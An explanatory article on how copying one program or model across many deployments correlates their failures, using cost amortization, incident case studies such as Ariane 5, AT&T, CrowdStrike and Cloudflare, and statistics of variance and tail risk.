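# Correlated failure when one program is copied across many deployments

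## Sharing the cost of one design among many copies

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when several machines fail because of one shared flaw or event. Software is unusually exposed to this because anyone who has a finished *program* (such as a piece of software or a trained model) can copy it exactly, and each running instance, or *copy*, carries the design's flaws into its *deployment*, the place where it is used. Reliability engineers encountered the problem in backup systems that failed together with the systems they backed up. Computer-security researchers encountered it in networks where almost every machine ran the same operating system, and plant pathologists had known it for much longer from fields sown with a single variety. In each case, uniformity saves money but makes it possible for many failures to happen together.

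Reusing software is cheap because nearly all the money goes into the design, and another copy costs next to nothing. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the savings from open-source software, the freely reusable programs found in 96 percent of codebases. Writing the widely used programs once would cost about $4.15 billion, according to heise online's *Harvard study*, while having every company write its own would cost $8.8 trillion. The researchers also estimate, in an abstract quoted by Willison (2025), that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software as they now do if open-source software did not exist. Firms would not really spend $8.8 trillion, since they would buy from one another or go without. But that figure is about 2,000 times the cost of writing the programs once, so reuse would still be clearly cheaper even after a very generous correction.

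### The best program for a given machine

Before we can divide the effort of designing a good program among its copies, we need a theory of what makes a program good. In the classical account of rationality, which concerns actions, a perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. No physical machine can do this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time and circumstances change in the meantime. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it would run out of time before it could play it.

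Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, moved the choice from actions to programs. Their definition has four ingredients. There is a machine *M*, and the set of all programs that *M* can run. There is a set of environments **E** in which the machine may find itself, each with a probability *p(E)*. And there is a utility function *U*, which gives a score to a complete history, meaning the whole sequence of states through which the environment passes while the program runs. The value of a program *l* is its average score over the environments, weighted by their probabilities, and a *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program with the highest value:

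$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\text{history that } l \text{ produces on } M \text{ in } E)$$

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that *M* can run, and "argmax" selects the one with the greatest value. Slow deliberation needs no separate penalty, because a program that takes too long to decide produces a worse history. The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not represent it.

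Under this definition, the standard is always attainable. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that they could not yet say which. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) gives nearly the same formula, which also compares whole programs.

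Two features of the definition matter for copying. It has no term for the effort of finding the best program, so that effort has to be accounted for separately. It also makes most sense for a program that will face many situations, since repeated use makes a general program worth designing. Russell and Subramanian note in a footnote that if the designer builds an agent for a single decision in a single situation, their standard coincides with an older one, which requires only the best deliberation about that decision.

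### Whole histories and sums of episodes

Because *U* applies to a whole history, the designer can score that history in any way. A postal service could consider a day when every sorting centre stops far worse than a thousand separate days when one centre stops, perhaps because neighbouring centres can take a stopped centre's mail only if they are still running. The general definition already allows for that preference.

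To prove theorems, though, Russell and Subramanian used a narrower class of problems, which they call *episodic*. In an episodic problem, the history is a series of episodes, each ending with an action. The environment then resets to a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the utility of the history is the sum of the utilities of its episodes. A program with higher expected utility than another on a single episode therefore also has higher expected utility over the whole history, so the designer can treat each episode as a separate decision problem.

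Their example is an automated mail sorter. An episode starts when a letter arrives and ends when the machine sends it to a bin. The machine scores 1 for the correct bin and 0 for a wrong one. It may also reject a letter it cannot read, which scores at least as much as a wrong bin. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has decided. Their design prevents this because the machine gets a signal when a letter is coming and acts on the best answer it has. In simulation they compared the best single recognition network with the best sequence of networks, which ran quick networks first and slower, more accurate ones after. At about six letters a minute, the sequence did about 7 percent better with no extra hardware.

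The additive assumption is reasonable for letters, because ten misrouted letters do about ten times the harm of one, whether they go astray on the same morning or over a year. But the episodes in Russell and Subramanian's paper follow one another on a single machine, so they assume additivity only across time. Adding up the results of a thousand machines in a thousand places also assumes additivity across places. People who account for shared design costs usually make this further assumption, mostly without stating it.

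### Dividing the design cost

Suppose *n* deployments use one design that cost *D* to make. Over some period each deployment can expect a benefit *B* from the program and a loss *L* from its failures. The amortized value of one deployment is then

$$v = B - L - \frac{D}{n}$$

*Amortization*, the division in the last term, spreads the one-time cost of a design over all its uses. A $10 million design costs $10,000 per user when a thousand users share it. The formula holds *B* and *L* constant as the number of copies grows, so in the formula every additional deployment makes all the others better off.

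Sharing the cost of a design among many copies also changes how much is worth spending on it. If a better design costs an extra *ΔD* and raises *B − L* by *g* at each of *n* deployments, the extra spending pays for itself once *n* exceeds *ΔD/g*. With enough customers, an improvement too small for any one of them to notice can justify a large expense.

Developers of language models make the same calculation. Training a model is a one-time cost, while the cost of running it recurs with every token (roughly, a word fragment) it produces. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) compares a small model with a large one of equal quality. The small model needs longer training to reach that quality but is cheaper to run, so it costs less overall once the number of tokens it produces exceeds the extra training cost divided by the saving per token. A common rule of thumb is to train a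 model on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to draw 2 trillion tokens from it over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead reduces total computation by 17 percent. The argument for training on more data also applies to systems that make several attempts at each request. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), the computation needed to serve a token grows with the size of the model times the number of attempts, so a model half as large can make twice as many attempts with the same computation.

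In these examples, spending more on the design lowers running costs but doesn't guarantee fewer flaws. The same arithmetic would apply if the extra spending did reduce flaws.

### One program in a thousand sorting centres

The mail sorter example can be extended to a whole postal network, using invented numbers that are round so they are easy to check. A postal service has 1,000 sorting centres, all running the same address-reading program, which cost $10 million to design. Each centre gains $50,000 a year from the program. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that something triggers a hidden flaw in the program and stops every centre that runs it, at a cost of $200,000 per centre.

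| First year | Per centre | All 1,000 centres |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Share of design cost | −$10,000 | −$10 million |
| Expected loss (1% of $200,000) | −$2,000 | −$2 million |
| Net value | $38,000 | $38 million |

The setting, at least, is realistic. The US Postal Service has used machines to read addresses since 1965 (USPS Office of Inspector General, *Postal Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and it operates more than 8,500 automated systems at 313 facilities (USPS Office of Inspector General, *Technology, Infrastructure, and Site Security Review*, 2025). It also distributes models centrally. In 2021, Nvidia's software was supplying AI models for systems at 195 postal sites (Nextgov, *USPS Turns to AI at the Edge to Boost Package Processing*, 2021).

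Another $5 million of testing by the designers would halve the chance of the stoppage to 0.5 percent, saving each centre $1,000 a year in expected losses. The testing would pay for itself in five years with 1,000 centres, or in one year with 5,000. To this extent copying improves safety, since a large network can afford to look for flaws that a small one would have to accept.

The calculation needs some care when the number of copies is uncertain. Suppose a vendor pays for the testing and has an 80 percent chance of selling to 2,000 centres and a 20 percent chance of selling to 20,000. The average is 5,600 centres, above the break-even point of 5,000, so on average the testing pays for itself within the year, but there is an 80 percent chance that it will not. Zhao and Ren make the same point about demand for a model's output. The expected saving depends only on average demand, but the chance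 of any saving depends on how demand is distributed.

Software engineers define the "hidden flaw" in the example in terms of demands. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses *demand* to mean one complete situation to which a program must respond, which may be a single letter or a long sequence of sensor readings from an overheating reactor. The *failure set* is all the demands that the program handles wrongly. A program that has failed on a demand will fail again whenever exactly the same demand returns, until someone removes the fault. In practice the repetition can be hard to see, because the demand may include details that nobody recorded, such as what else the computer was doing. Removing a fault means taking some demands out of the failure set.

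The program's errors are regular, but they still have a probability because it is uncertain which demands will arrive. Littlewood and colleagues call the probabilities of the various demands the *demand profile*. The chance of failure on the next demand is the total probability of the demands in the failure set. Two centres with identical programs have identical failure sets, but one may fail far more often because it gets different mail.

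A real postal error shows how a failure set can go unnoticed for years. The Postal Service checks postage with a central system that accepts package measurements only from machines on a list. One type of sorting machine was renamed in 2011, but the tracking records kept using the old name. These machines handled about 49 percent of packages in processing facilities in late 2025, by the figures in the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Technical Errors Caused Revenue Loss* (2026). When staff finally updated the records, nobody added the new name to the list. From March 2026 the system ignored 30 to 50 million scans a week, and by the end of May it had missed $22.6 million in postage, as Morton reports in *USPS Coding Error Missed $22.6 Million In Postage*. Scans under the new name had always been in the failure set, but none arrived until the records were updated. This case is similar to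 the invented one but not an instance of it, because one central program served many machines.

The *expectation* of a loss is the average of all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Each centre has a 1 percent chance a year of stopping and losing $200,000, and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected loss is $2,000 a year. *Variance* is the average squared distance of outcomes from the expectation. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the original units, and for one centre it is about $19,900, or about ten times the expected loss. *Correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for quantities that are independent. If two centres stop independently, the probability that both stop in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If one flaw stops both or neither, the probability is 1 in 100 and the correlation is 1.

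The expected loss across 1,000 centres is 1,000 times that of one, or $2 million, whether or not the centres fail together. Suppose a second postal service has the same design cost per centre, but each centre has its own flaw, with an independent 1 percent chance of stopping only that centre. Its first-year value is also $38,000 per centre. About ten of its centres stop in a typical year, while in the first service either all of them stop or none do. A manager who knows only the $38,000 figure cannot tell which of the two services she runs.

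## How identical copies come to fail together

Identical copies have the same failure set, but a copy fails only when it receives a demand from that set, and demands usually reach different copies at different times. Suppose the address-reading program in the thousand sorting centres misreads a certain handwritten 7. A few letters with that 7 arrive each day, scattered among the centres, which misroute them without ever failing together. For all the centres to fail in the same hour, some event, called the *trigger*, must send each of them a demand from the failure set in that hour.

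A short formula makes this more exact. Let *q* be the probability that a copy meets a demand from its failure set in a given hour. The probability that two particular copies both fail in that hour is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Because the two copies share one failure set, $\rho$ depends only on how the demands arrive. It is 0 if they arrive independently and 1 if both copies always get the same ones. Even a weak connection matters a great deal. With *q* at 1 in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.1 makes a double failure about a hundred times as likely as it would be with independent demands.

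The simplest accidental trigger is the same input at the same moment, as when two computers on one aircraft read the same airspeed. Copies that have no contact with each other can still share a calendar. Many older programs count time in seconds from the start of 1970 and store the count as a 32-bit signed number, which cannot go above 2,147,483,647. The count will pass that limit on 19 January 2038, and every program that still works this way will overflow at the same moment, wherever it is. An outside event can do the same. If the government introduced a new postcode format, all thousand sorting centres would start receiving it within days. Finally, a vendor can send one update to every copy. The update may contain a new flaw, or it may be a harmless-looking file that the existing program happens to handle wrongly. (Attackers can also send a bad demand to every copy on purpose.)

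In all these examples, the copies fail from a common cause. In a *cascade*, the failure of one copy produces the demand that makes the next one fail. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the copies disconnected from one another, with nothing else changed. The date in 2038 would still stop every copy, but a cascade would end with the first one. Slowing or cutting the connections can therefore stop a cascade, but it would not prevent the 2038 failure.

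### A backup with the same software

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the findings of the board that investigated the loss. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate its orientation and velocity. The two had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the main computer would switch to immediately if the active one failed.

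The flaw was in code that converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. A larger number caused an error, and the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80 percent, having reasoned that those values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

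The reasoning held for Ariane 4, the earlier rocket that used almost the same unit, because its trajectory kept the number within range for as long as the calculation ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The number passed the limit at 36.7 seconds and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

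The calculation served no purpose by then. It aligned the unit before lift-off, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the ground crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have common software, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

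The flight itself triggered the failure in both units, since both measured the same motion. The fault had existed for years, but only the units on Ariane 4 avoided the failure, because no Ariane 4 flight could produce the large values that triggered it. The project could have found the problem on the ground by feeding the units simulated signals from an Ariane 5 trajectory. But the unit's specification left out that trajectory, and in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead of the real units in its full-flight simulations, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified.

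A second unit is very good protection against broken parts, which seldom disable both units on the same flight, but it added no protection against the velocity error. Lions traces the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, where switching off a faulty unit and relying on the other makes sense. Here the rule switched off two units whose hardware was healthy. The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) included stopping the alignment calculation after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detected a fault, but none of them gave the backup a different program.

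### A failure that passed from switch to switch

A precautionary shutdown also caused much of the damage in AT&T's long-distance telephone network on 15 January 1990. The network routed its calls through 114 large switches of one model, the 4ESS. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reprints an explanation that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave the magazine *Telephony* that month. In mid-December AT&T had loaded new software into all 114 switches, partly to make them react faster when a neighbouring switch came back into service. Under the old software, a switch that had recovered sent out a message that it was back, and its neighbours double-checked. Under the new software, it began sending calls again without that message, and the first call to reach a neighbour made that neighbour reset its internal records and mark the switch as working.

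The flaw appeared only if a second call arrived during that reset, and it took a month for this to bring down the network:

1. A piece of equipment attached to the New York switch developed a fault. The switch stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it reinitialized the equipment, and sent a message about this to the switches linked to it.
2. The New York switch resumed work and began sending out calls.
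3. A neighbouring switch received one of these calls and started to reset its records. A second call arrived before it had finished. Its software tried to execute a meaningless instruction, and the switch shut down to avoid spreading the problem.
4. The neighbour sent out a message that it was out of service, reset itself and began sending out calls. These calls put the switches linked to it in the position that it had been in at step 3.

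This was a cascade, because each failure began with another switch's recovery. AT&T ended it by reducing the number of messages on the network, which gave the switches time to finish resetting. But the failure could spread across the country only because every switch had the same flaw. A switch with the old software would presumably have double-checked its neighbour and kept running.

The outage lasted about nine hours and cut AT&T's capacity by 50 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Switches kept recovering between failures, and a switch that had finished resetting before the second call arrived did not fail at all, which is probably why half the capacity survived. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that AT&T normally carried about 80 million calls a day and that millions did not get through. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a later account, puts the number of blocked calls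 at over 50 million. That seems high, since 80 million calls a day averages about 30 million in nine hours, and the outage fell on a public holiday, when traffic was lighter than usual. The higher figure may include redialled calls.

### One file for every machine

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a file to its customers' Windows computers, and millions of them crashed. The computers ran CrowdStrike's program Falcon, which runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and watches for attacks. The file contained new rules for spotting attack techniques. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

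The flaw dated from February, when CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of Falcon with a new template for rules about how programs on one machine communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, because a wildcard matches any value and Falcon didn't need to read the missing one. The tests used a wildcard there, as did the four rules that CrowdStrike sent out in March and April, which all worked as expected.

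One of the two new rules in the July file required a specific value in the 21st field. When Windows next reported a communication between programs, Falcon tried to read the 21st value, went past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed the operating system. CrowdStrike's separate program for checking files before release had approved this one because the file matched the definition, which wrongly said that the code would supply 21 values.

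The customers' computers all ran Windows and Falcon. They belonged to different organizations and did different work, so an ordinary flaw in Falcon might have crashed a few of them each week. But this file gave them all the same input within the same 78 minutes. CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not release these files in stages.

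Macs and Linux machines were unaffected because they do not use the file, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* notes. Windows machines with Falcon versions older than 7.11 were unaffected because they lacked the flawed template. Many other Windows machines had the same flaw as the ones that crashed, but escaped because they were offline for the whole 78 minutes. Repairing the crashed machines took far longer than withdrawing the file. On 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

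Sixteen months later, Cloudflare brought down much of its own network with another routine file. The company carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and it uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The model relies on about 60 features, which are individual traits of a request. Every few minutes a database query produces a new file listing the features, and Cloudflare sends the file to every machine in its network. To save time, the software on those machines sets aside memory in advance for at most 200 features.

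Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query listed columns without specifying a database. Before the change it had access to only one database. Afterwards it also had access to a second, and the resulting duplicates pushed the file over the limit of 200 features. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200.) The software could not handle a file over the limit, so it crashed, and from about 11:20 visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

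Cloudflare was changing the database one part at a time. This did not contain the failure, because whichever part ran the query supplied the file for the whole network. For a while good files alternated with bad ones, and the network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. They eventually stopped distributing new files and installed an old one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything was back to normal by 17:06. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019.

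Cloudflare happened to be moving its customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and both versions received the bad file. The new version returned errors. The old version kept passing traffic but gave every request a score of zero, which made real people look like bots. Customers on the old version who blocked bots would therefore have turned away many real visitors, while those who did not use the scores saw no effect. At 13:05 the engineers moved two internal services back to an earlier version, which reduced the damage even though the older software had a version of the same problem.

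### Faults that an identical backup survives

Despite these four cases, an identical backup can be very useful against software flaws, as the computer scientist Jim Gray found in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). Gray studied computers from the manufacturer Tandem, whose customers needed their systems to run almost without interruption. Tandem's machines ran important programs in pairs. One process (a running instance of the program) did the work, and if it detected an error, it stopped at once and its partner retried the operation.

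Gray examined the error logs of the spooler, a program that queues documents for printing, on several dozen systems. He counted 132 software faults. The partner also failed in one case and carried on in the other 131.

The partner could succeed because a demand includes the state of the computer as well as the request. Gray argued that most faults left in well-tested software cause a failure only under a rare combination of circumstances, such as a temporary device error, a full memory or two operations happening in an unlucky order. The partner receives the same request, but it starts from a clean state a moment later, so it faces a slightly different demand. Gray called a fault that disappears on a retry a *Heisenbug*, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and one that comes back a *Bohrbug*, because it is solid like the atom in Niels Bohr's model.

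The protection depends on the two processes being in different states. Gray also describes pairs that run in *lockstep*, executing the same instructions at the same time on separate processors. If one processor breaks, the other continues without a pause. But both processes pass through the same states, so any programming error stops both in the same way. Both arrangements use identical copies of the program, but they differ in whether the backup also reproduces the state that led to the failure.

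Gray's count is small and comes from a single program. It includes only one Bohrbug, so the true share of Bohrbugs could easily be several times higher. He also cites a study of IBM's MVS/XA operating system, where recovery routines succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with over 99 percent for Tandem's spooler. The figures are not strictly comparable, since a recovery routine can fail for reasons unrelated to the original fault, but the IBM result is a reason not to treat 131 out of 132 as typical.

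Even a backup that fails on every Bohrbug protects against many other failures. Gray collected reports of 166 failures on more than 2,000 Tandem systems over seven months. He excluded failures of new products with recurring problems and of disks that had no duplicate, which left 107. Software caused 25 percent of these, and mistakes in operating, configuring and maintaining the systems caused 42 percent. A copy of the system at another site has its own operators, hardware and building, so by Gray's reckoning it guards against the 75 percent of failures not caused by software.

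His explanation for the rarity of Bohrbugs is that they are easy to reproduce, so testing and long use remove them. But this happens only if the program meets the conditions that trigger them, so an old program used under new conditions can still have the kind of faults expected in a new one. The alignment software on Ariane 5 had flown for years on Ariane 4, and CrowdStrike's template had been in use for over four months. Both still contained repeatable faults because nothing had yet triggered them. A restart would not have saved the rocket, because it would still have been travelling too fast for the resulting value to fit in a 16-bit integer.

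The AT&T flaw is harder to classify. It depended on a second call arriving within a brief interval, which makes it a Heisenbug, and each switch did recover when it restarted. If only one switch had had the flaw, restarting it would probably have ended the problem. But they all had it, so every restart sent out the calls that caused the next failure. Gray's argument depends on the unlucky circumstances having passed by the time of the retry, and in this network the copies kept recreating them for one another.

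### Outages close together in time

Several failures in a short time are not enough to show a common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes technical problems in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The problems apparently followed routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked.

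Chance produces clusters of outages more often than one might expect. If large organizations averaged one newsworthy outage a week (an invented rate), and the outages were independent, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one week in the year had four or more, and about a 17 percent chance that at least one had five or more. People will notice such a week and look for an explanation, but give little thought to the weeks with no outages.

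During Cloudflare's outage, some of its engineers mistook a coincidence for a common cause. The company's public status page went down at about the same time as its network. Because the page ran on another company's infrastructure and did not depend on Cloudflare, they inferred that an attacker was targeting both. The evidence for a common cause on Ariane 5 was much stronger than timing. Investigators recovered both guidance units from the debris, read the circumstances of the failure from the units' memory, and reproduced the whole sequence in a simulation that used data from the flight.

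The outages of November 2026 may still have been linked by a rush to patch software. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that AI tools are uncovering new vulnerabilities, and that companies and institutions are racing to patch them before attackers can use them, which can cause glitches. That rush would make outages more frequent in many organizations during the same months, even though each outage had its own flaw and trigger.

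## What copying does to the average loss and to its spread

Each of the 1,000 sorting centres has a 1 percent chance of stopping in a year, so the expected number of stopped centres is 10, whether they share one program or each run a different one. This is because expected values add even when the events are not independent. For example, if two centres are independent, there is a 1.98 percent chance that exactly one stops and a 0.01 percent chance that both do, so the expected number is 0.0198 + 2 × 0.0001 = 0.02. If one flaw stops both or neither, there is a 1 percent chance that both stop, and the expected number is again 0.02.

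In practice, sharing a program may also change each centre's chance of stopping, for instance because a large network can afford more testing. Holding that chance at 1 percent isolates the effect of correlation, which changes how far the actual number of centres that stop differs from 10.

### From a thousand programs to one

A postal service could also choose something in between. Suppose it buys *k* *versions*, which are programs designed separately to do the same job, and installs each in an equal share of its *n* centres. A version stops each of its centres with probability *p*. The value of *p* is uncertain and varies independently from version to version, with mean *m* and variance *t*. (Separately written programs may in fact share mistakes, which would increase the spread.) For any given *p*, the centres stop independently of one another. The number of stopped centres, *N*, then has

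$$E[N] = nm, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(N) = n\big(m(1-m) - t\big) + \frac{n^2 t}{k}$$

If the postal service knew every version's *p*, each centre would add *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. Because the average of *p*² is *m*² + *t*, this averages *m*(1 − *m*) − *t*, and multiplying by *n* gives the first term. The second term comes from the uncertainty about *p*. A version in *n/k* centres stops an average of *np/k* of them, and this average has variance *n*²*t*/*k*². Adding up the *k* versions gives *n*²*t*/*k*.

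The first term comes from chance events at individual centres, which average out. In a network 100 times as large, the standard deviation from this term is only 10 times as large, so it is a tenth as large per centre. The second term grows with the square of *n*, so its standard deviation is 100 times as large in the larger network and unchanged per centre. Using more versions of the program reduces this term.

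In the mail example, a flaw stops either every centre that runs the program or none of them, so in any year *p* is 1 with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise 0. This makes *t* equal to *m*(1 − *m*), or 0.0099, its maximum for this *m*, and the first term disappears. The expected number of stopped centres is 10 however many versions there are, but the spread grows as the number of versions falls. The standard deviation is about 3 centres with 1,000 versions (a variance of 9.9), about 31 with ten, and about 99 with one. With a single version, either all 1,000 centres stop or none do.

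### Not knowing how good the program is

In that example, a shared trigger causes the correlation. But failures can be correlated even if every centre receives unrelated mail and no single event affects them all, because nobody knows in advance how good their shared program is.

Suppose the designers have a 90 percent chance of producing a good program and a 10 percent chance of producing a poor one. Each centre has a 0.5 percent chance of stopping in a year with the good program and a 5.5 percent chance with the poor one. The average is still 1 percent, but a network of 1,000 centres that all run the same program will have about 5 stoppages a year if the program is good and about 55 if it is poor. Here *t* is 0.000225, so with a single program the first term of the variance is about 9.7 and the second is 225. The standard deviation is about 15 centres, compared with 3 if each centre had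 a separately designed program.

The failures are correlated because one centre's stoppage is evidence that the shared program is a poor one, even though it does nothing to any other centre. When one centre stops, the chance that the program is poor rises from 10 percent to 55 percent, and the chance that any other given centre will stop that year rises from 1 percent to about 3.3 percent. Someone who already knew which program the designers had produced would see no correlation. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, handles a possibly biased coin the same way, by working out the chances for each possible bias and then averaging them.

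Nuclear engineers call this effect *state-of-knowledge correlation*. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) explains that it arises because engineers know the same things about the failure rates of identical components, and lists it separately from common-cause failure. To estimate accident risk, engineers simulate a plant many times, drawing failure rates from the range they consider plausible. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Electric Power Research Institute, 2008) says that each run should draw one failure rate and use it for all the similar pumps. If they drew a separate rate for each pump, high and low rates would partly cancel out and the results would look too certain.

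Drawing a single rate also raises the estimated frequency of accidents that require two pumps to fail. The expected number of failed pumps stays the same, but the probability that two particular pumps both fail is *m*² + *t* instead of *m*². If the uncertainty about the failure rate has a lognormal distribution (a common choice for estimates that may be off by a large factor) with a 95th percentile ten times the median, the probability of a double failure is about seven times *m*².

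For whole plants, though, EPRI reports that the effect was usually small, adding less than 10 percent to the estimated frequency of core damage in several models. Core damage can happen in many ways, most of which do not depend on two similar components failing together. Engineers also usually add a separate allowance for common-cause failures, which tends to have a larger effect. EPRI makes an exception for accidents in which several valves rupture at once, where the correlation can be significant.

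It is easier to learn whether a program is good or poor than to discover a flaw that only a rare trigger exposes. With 1,000 centres, a poor program in the example above would cause four or five stoppages a month and a good one about one every two months, so the postal service would soon know which it had. A flaw with a rare trigger causes no stoppages until the trigger occurs. If the trigger has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, there is a 37 percent chance that it will not occur in a century.

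### A thousand centres that count as ten

The correlation between two centres that run the same program is

$$r = \frac{t}{m(1-m)}$$

It is 1 in the all-or-nothing example and about 0.023 in the example of the good and poor programs. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated observations carry, which also applies here. The *effective number* of independent trials is

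$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

This is the number of independent centres whose average would vary as much as the average of the *n* correlated ones. With 1,000 centres and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1,000 / (1 + 99.9), or about 9.9. With a million centres it is still only 10.0, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*. Even the correlation of 0.023, which would be hard to notice in data from any two centres, makes 1,000 centres equivalent to only 42 independent ones.

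If centres failed independently, the share stopped each year would come close to its expected value as the network grew, by the law of large numbers, and a large enough network could count on losing about 1 percent of its centres annually. When failures are correlated, the variance of that share approaches *rm*(1 − *m*) instead of zero, where *r* is the correlation between centres and *m* is the expected share. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays above about 3.1 percentage points however large the network is, which is about three times the expected share.

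The law of large numbers still holds for any particular program, but the average converges to that program's own *p*. In the example of the good and poor programs, a network of a million centres would lose almost exactly 0.5 percent or almost exactly 5.5 percent, and never about 1 percent. If a shared trigger strikes independently from year to year, averaging over many years can reduce the spread, but a single all-or-nothing program would need 1,000 years to produce an average as steady as the one that 1,000 independent programs produce in a single year.

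Dividing the network into regions does not help either. Suppose the postal service has 500 centres in the north and 500 in the south, and the losses at any two centres have a correlation of 0.1. The correlation between the two regional totals is then 0.98, because the centres' independent variations largely cancel in each total, while their shared variation adds up. Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010) observed this amplification of small correlations in US flood damage claims in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*.

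In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) apply the formulas for *r* and the effective number to measurements from teams made up of copies of one language model. Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, which varies from question to question. The copies can be highly correlated without communicating, because the same questions are hard for all of them.

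*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), by the same researchers, measured the effect using 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Each model answered every question hundreds of times, with some randomness in each attempt. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent, compared with the 74 to 79 percent expected if the errors on each question had been independent and centred on the truth. A model's answers to any one question varied independently around its usual answer, which was often far from the truth. All the copies received the same question, so the 0.906 correlation does not apply to copies with unrelated inputs.

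### Measuring the worst years

Two networks can have the same average, standard deviation and correlation and still have very different worst years. In the postal service with ten all-or-nothing programs, no program fails in about nine years out of ten, and in most of the others one program fails and stops 100 centres. Suppose a second service has a single program with a 0.1 percent chance each year of stopping all 1,000 centres, and in other years each centre independently has about a 0.9 percent chance of stopping. Both services expect 10 stoppages a year, with a standard deviation of about 31 and an average correlation between centres of 0.099. But the second service will lose its whole network about once in a thousand years, while the first almost certainly never will. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found the same problem in groups of different language models, which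 were all wrong together far more often than it had predicted from their average correlation.

Banks and insurers therefore measure the tail of the distribution, meaning its rare and large losses. *Value at risk* at the 99 percent level is the smallest amount that losses have at least a 99 percent chance of not exceeding. *Expected shortfall* at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases. For the all-or-nothing programs, measured in stopped centres at $200,000 each, they come out as follows:

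| | 1,000 programs | 10 programs | 1 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 31 | 99 |
| Value at risk (99%) | 18 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall (99%) | 19 | 144 | 1,000 |

The single program looks the safest by value at risk, because it has exactly a 99 percent chance of causing no loss and the measure excludes the remaining 1 percent. If the chance of a stoppage were 1.01 percent, value at risk would jump from zero to 1,000 centres, or $200 million.

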